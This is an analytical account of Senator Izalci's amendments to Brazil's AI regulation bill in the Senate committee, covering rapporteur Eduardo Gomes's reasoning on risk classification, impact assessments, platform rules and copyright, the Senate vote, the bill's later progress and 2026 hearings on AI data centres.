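Amendment 104 removed large scale as a criterion for classing a system as high-risk. Gomes had rejected it in July but reconsidered. At the meeting of 28 November, transcribed in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he said that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could have imposed a heavy regulatory burden. This is a good argument if "scale" refers to training data, because a criterion that nearly every system meets can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. The argument is weaker if "scale" refers to the number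 of people a system affects, since a faulty system does more harm when more people depend on it. Gomes spoke of scale of use elsewhere in his speech.

Izalci's Amendment 109 was one of ten, from several senators, that Gomes partly accepted to cut what he called excessive requirements for algorithmic impact assessments, so Izalci was only partly responsible for that change. Gomes had already responded to an amendment by Mara Gabrilli by making the preliminary assessment voluntary. In this assessment, a company works out how risky its own system is. The two changes could reinforce each other, because a company that skips the preliminary assessment may not realise that its system is high-risk and needs an algorithmic impact assessment.

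Amendment 183 made the most important change. An earlier version of the bill put AI used by internet platforms on the high-risk list, which could have covered the systems that social networks use to recommend posts. Izalci, Mecias de Jesus of the Republicanos party, and Marcos Rogério of the Liberal Party filed amendments against this. Gomes took the platforms' systems off the list, saying that the provision was too generic and that its imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors and on freedom of expression.

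Vague wording is a good reason to rewrite a provision but a weaker reason to delete it. High-risk status would have required platforms to study and reduce the risks of their systems, not to take down particular posts, though a regulator judging those studies could still have pressured platforms over the content they showed. Gomes could have chosen a narrower version, but he rejected the amendments that would have kept or altered the provision.

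He went further the same day and removed risks to the integrity of information and to the democratic process from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. He made this change in response to an amendment by Rogério, not Izalci.

Amendments 185 and 187 concerned copyright. Gomes partly accepted them along with several others, saying that he wanted to balance the affected sectors' interests without unduly restricting authors' rights. He did not say which side each amendment favoured, so his explanation does not show whether Izalci sided with the artists or the technology companies.

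### The amendments that Gomes rejected

Gomes's reasons for rejecting the amendments show that Izalci had wanted the bill to go further in the same direction. Amendment 184 sought to limit the duties on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) and generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Gomes replied that the text already made clear that these duties applied to models with systemic risk, roughly those that could cause widespread harm. The amendment may therefore have been partly unnecessary, but it concerned the part of the bill that deals most directly with the dangers of the most powerful models.

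Amendment 181 dealt with companies that change an AI system made by someone else. Under the bill, such a company can take on a different role, with different duties. Izalci and two other senators wanted this to happen only after substantial or structural changes to the system, not when a company merely gave it a new purpose. Gomes answered that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. He was right, given how the bill works. A chatbot built to answer customers' questions could do far more harm if a company used it to screen job applicants, even if the software stayed the same.

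Amendment 182 proposed further changes to the preliminary and impact assessments. Gomes said he had already loosened those rules considerably, in the name of economic freedom. Amendment 186 concerned the rules for classifying systems by risk. Gomes rejected it and two similar proposals but said he had drawn on them to improve the text. He insisted on keeping the high-risk list open, partly because a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies with risky uses that nobody had thought to include.

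Amendment 138 was about penalties. Gomes grouped it with others about whether a company could receive several penalties for the same conduct, so Izalci probably wanted to prevent that.

Amendment 140, on protecting workers, came closest to being accepted. On 28 November Gomes announced that he had partly accepted it, together with amendments by other senators, and would add support for training programmes to the bill. A week later he kept this provision but credited it to an amendment by Fabiano Contarato, of the Workers' Party, and listed Izalci's as rejected.

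Gomes gave no reasons at either meeting for rejecting the other six: 37, 39, 40, 137, 139 and 141.

### The case for stricter rules

Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party, supported the committee's text as the best available compromise but argued for stronger protection on several points. He wrote amendment 179, one of those that would have kept or altered the provision on internet platforms. In the 5 December debate he said that people who work through apps were already losing their work without knowing why. He thought that recruitment and dismissal would soon be automated too, and that a company could set an algorithm to hire only white people or to dismiss someone for the slightest mistake. He wanted workers to have a right to human review of such decisions.

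Costa did not mention Izalci, but his example is a good argument against cutting impact assessments, as amendment 109 helped to do. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the system turns down black applicants more often. The company can find out by testing the system on many applicants, and an impact assessment gives it a reason to do so. Human review helps people who complain, but an assessment can also protect those who never learn they have grounds to complain. Izalci's side could reply that long assessments cost money and that small companies would struggle most to pay for them, but this is a better argument for reducing the duties of small companies than for reducing them for every company.

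Costa also defended rules on the integrity of information. He said that if someone pays for an AI system to write an article, the company behind the system should have some responsibility for its accuracy, and that the rules were not about people who spread false news. Rogério asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Izalci did not join this exchange. His amendment on platforms served Rogério's cause, but he gave innovation as the reason for his work on the bill.

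Randolfe Rodrigues, also of the Workers' Party, wanted the law to curb deepfakes and manipulation, and said he would contest two of Rogério's successful amendments on the Senate floor. He also presented a letter supporting Gomes's text for its protection of copyright. The signatories included the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other bodies representing artists, publishers and the press had written to senators that April to ask for such rules. Costa compared creative work to the iron a metalworking factory has to buy, and saw no reason why AI companies should get their raw material free.

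Digital-rights groups disputed the idea that regulation and innovation conflict. *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), which the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote before Izalci filed any amendments, argued that AI systems reproduce existing discrimination unless their makers attend to transparency and diversity from the design stage. Regulation could therefore steer AI towards innovation, education and scientific progress, partly because hospitals and schools have more reason to trust and buy a system that someone has checked. But the checks cost money, and the coalition does not show which of them are worth paying for.

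The coalition still wanted the weakened bill to pass. Paula Guedes, a coalition member, stressed that approving it was urgent, according to Brasil de Fato. Gomes named the coalition among the text's supporters, alongside the National Confederation of Industry and the banks' federation.

### Lobbying by technology companies

Technology companies had also pushed for a lighter bill. Brasil de Fato reported that an earlier attempt to vote in the committee failed because of lobbying by these companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and resistance from the right and far right. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* attributed the delays to objections from business and the large technology companies. It also mentioned resistance to making companies responsible for content, and said Gomes had changed rules that raised businesses'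 costs.

Amendment 183 gave the platforms something they wanted, but this does not show that they asked Izalci for it or helped him write it. Neither news report connects him with their lobbying. He had his own reasons for favouring lighter rules, and senators from other parties made similar proposals. The companies' pressure on the committee as a whole is better documented, and it probably made Gomes more willing to accept amendments like Izalci's.

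### The Senate vote and the bill's progress since

The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll call, so individual votes were not recorded. Four senators asked the Senate to note their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Izalci was not among them, which fits his praise for the text five days earlier, but he may have been absent.

Senators had filed 45 more amendments for the floor vote, none of them Izalci's. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The parties also dropped their requests for separate votes, so the Senate approved the committee's text, changing only the wording of one article. The approved text kept all the changes Izalci had won in committee.

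The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which gave it to a special committee in April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 3 August 2026 that committee was still waiting for his report, according to Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026), the transcript of a hearing by an advisory council of Congress. The bill will return to the Senate if the Chamber changes it. Izalci could also vote on it as a federal deputy if it is still in the Chamber when he moves there in February 2027.

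Copyright was the main dispute at that hearing. The Senate's text requires AI companies to pay for protected works they use in training, with limited exceptions. Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, feared that this would drive training abroad. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, Brazilian authors whose work is used in another country have to rely on that country's law. If that law allows training without payment, the authors get nothing and Brazil also loses the industry. Branco added that large companies could afford licences but start-ups might not, and that the money would go to the rights holders, who are often not the authors.

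Branco's argument resembles Izalci's warning about depending on other countries, though Izalci did not apply that warning to copyright. The argument is strongest for companies that can easily choose where to train their models. Branco did not reject payment altogether, but suggested gradual or different terms according to a company's size. This would address his concern about start-ups but would not stop large companies from training elsewhere.

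### AI data centres

In 2026 the science committee held several hearings on Bill 3018 of 2024, which would regulate data centres for AI. Senado Federal's *Ata da 26ª Reunião* (2026), the minutes of the 4 August hearing, attributes one of the requests for that hearing to Izalci and Vanderlan Cardoso. Teresa Leitão, who chaired it, credited the request to Cardoso alone. Izalci, Cardoso and 14 other committee members did not attend. Leitão and Damares Alves were the only senators present.

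Some speakers criticised how companies were building data centres in Brazil. Igor Britto, of the consumer group Idec, said that data centres run around the clock and cannot avoid the hours when electricity is scarce, so other customers would pay for new power plants and lines through their bills. He proposed an extra charge on the largest users, based on the costs they impose on the grid, and strict environmental licensing because of the water data centres use.

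Leitão had asked for specialists in environmental and social questions to be included, and noted that other senators had already suggested speakers. The criticisms therefore do not indicate Izalci's own view. His request shows that he wanted the committee to examine AI data centres, but not whether he favoured the charge or the stricter licensing.
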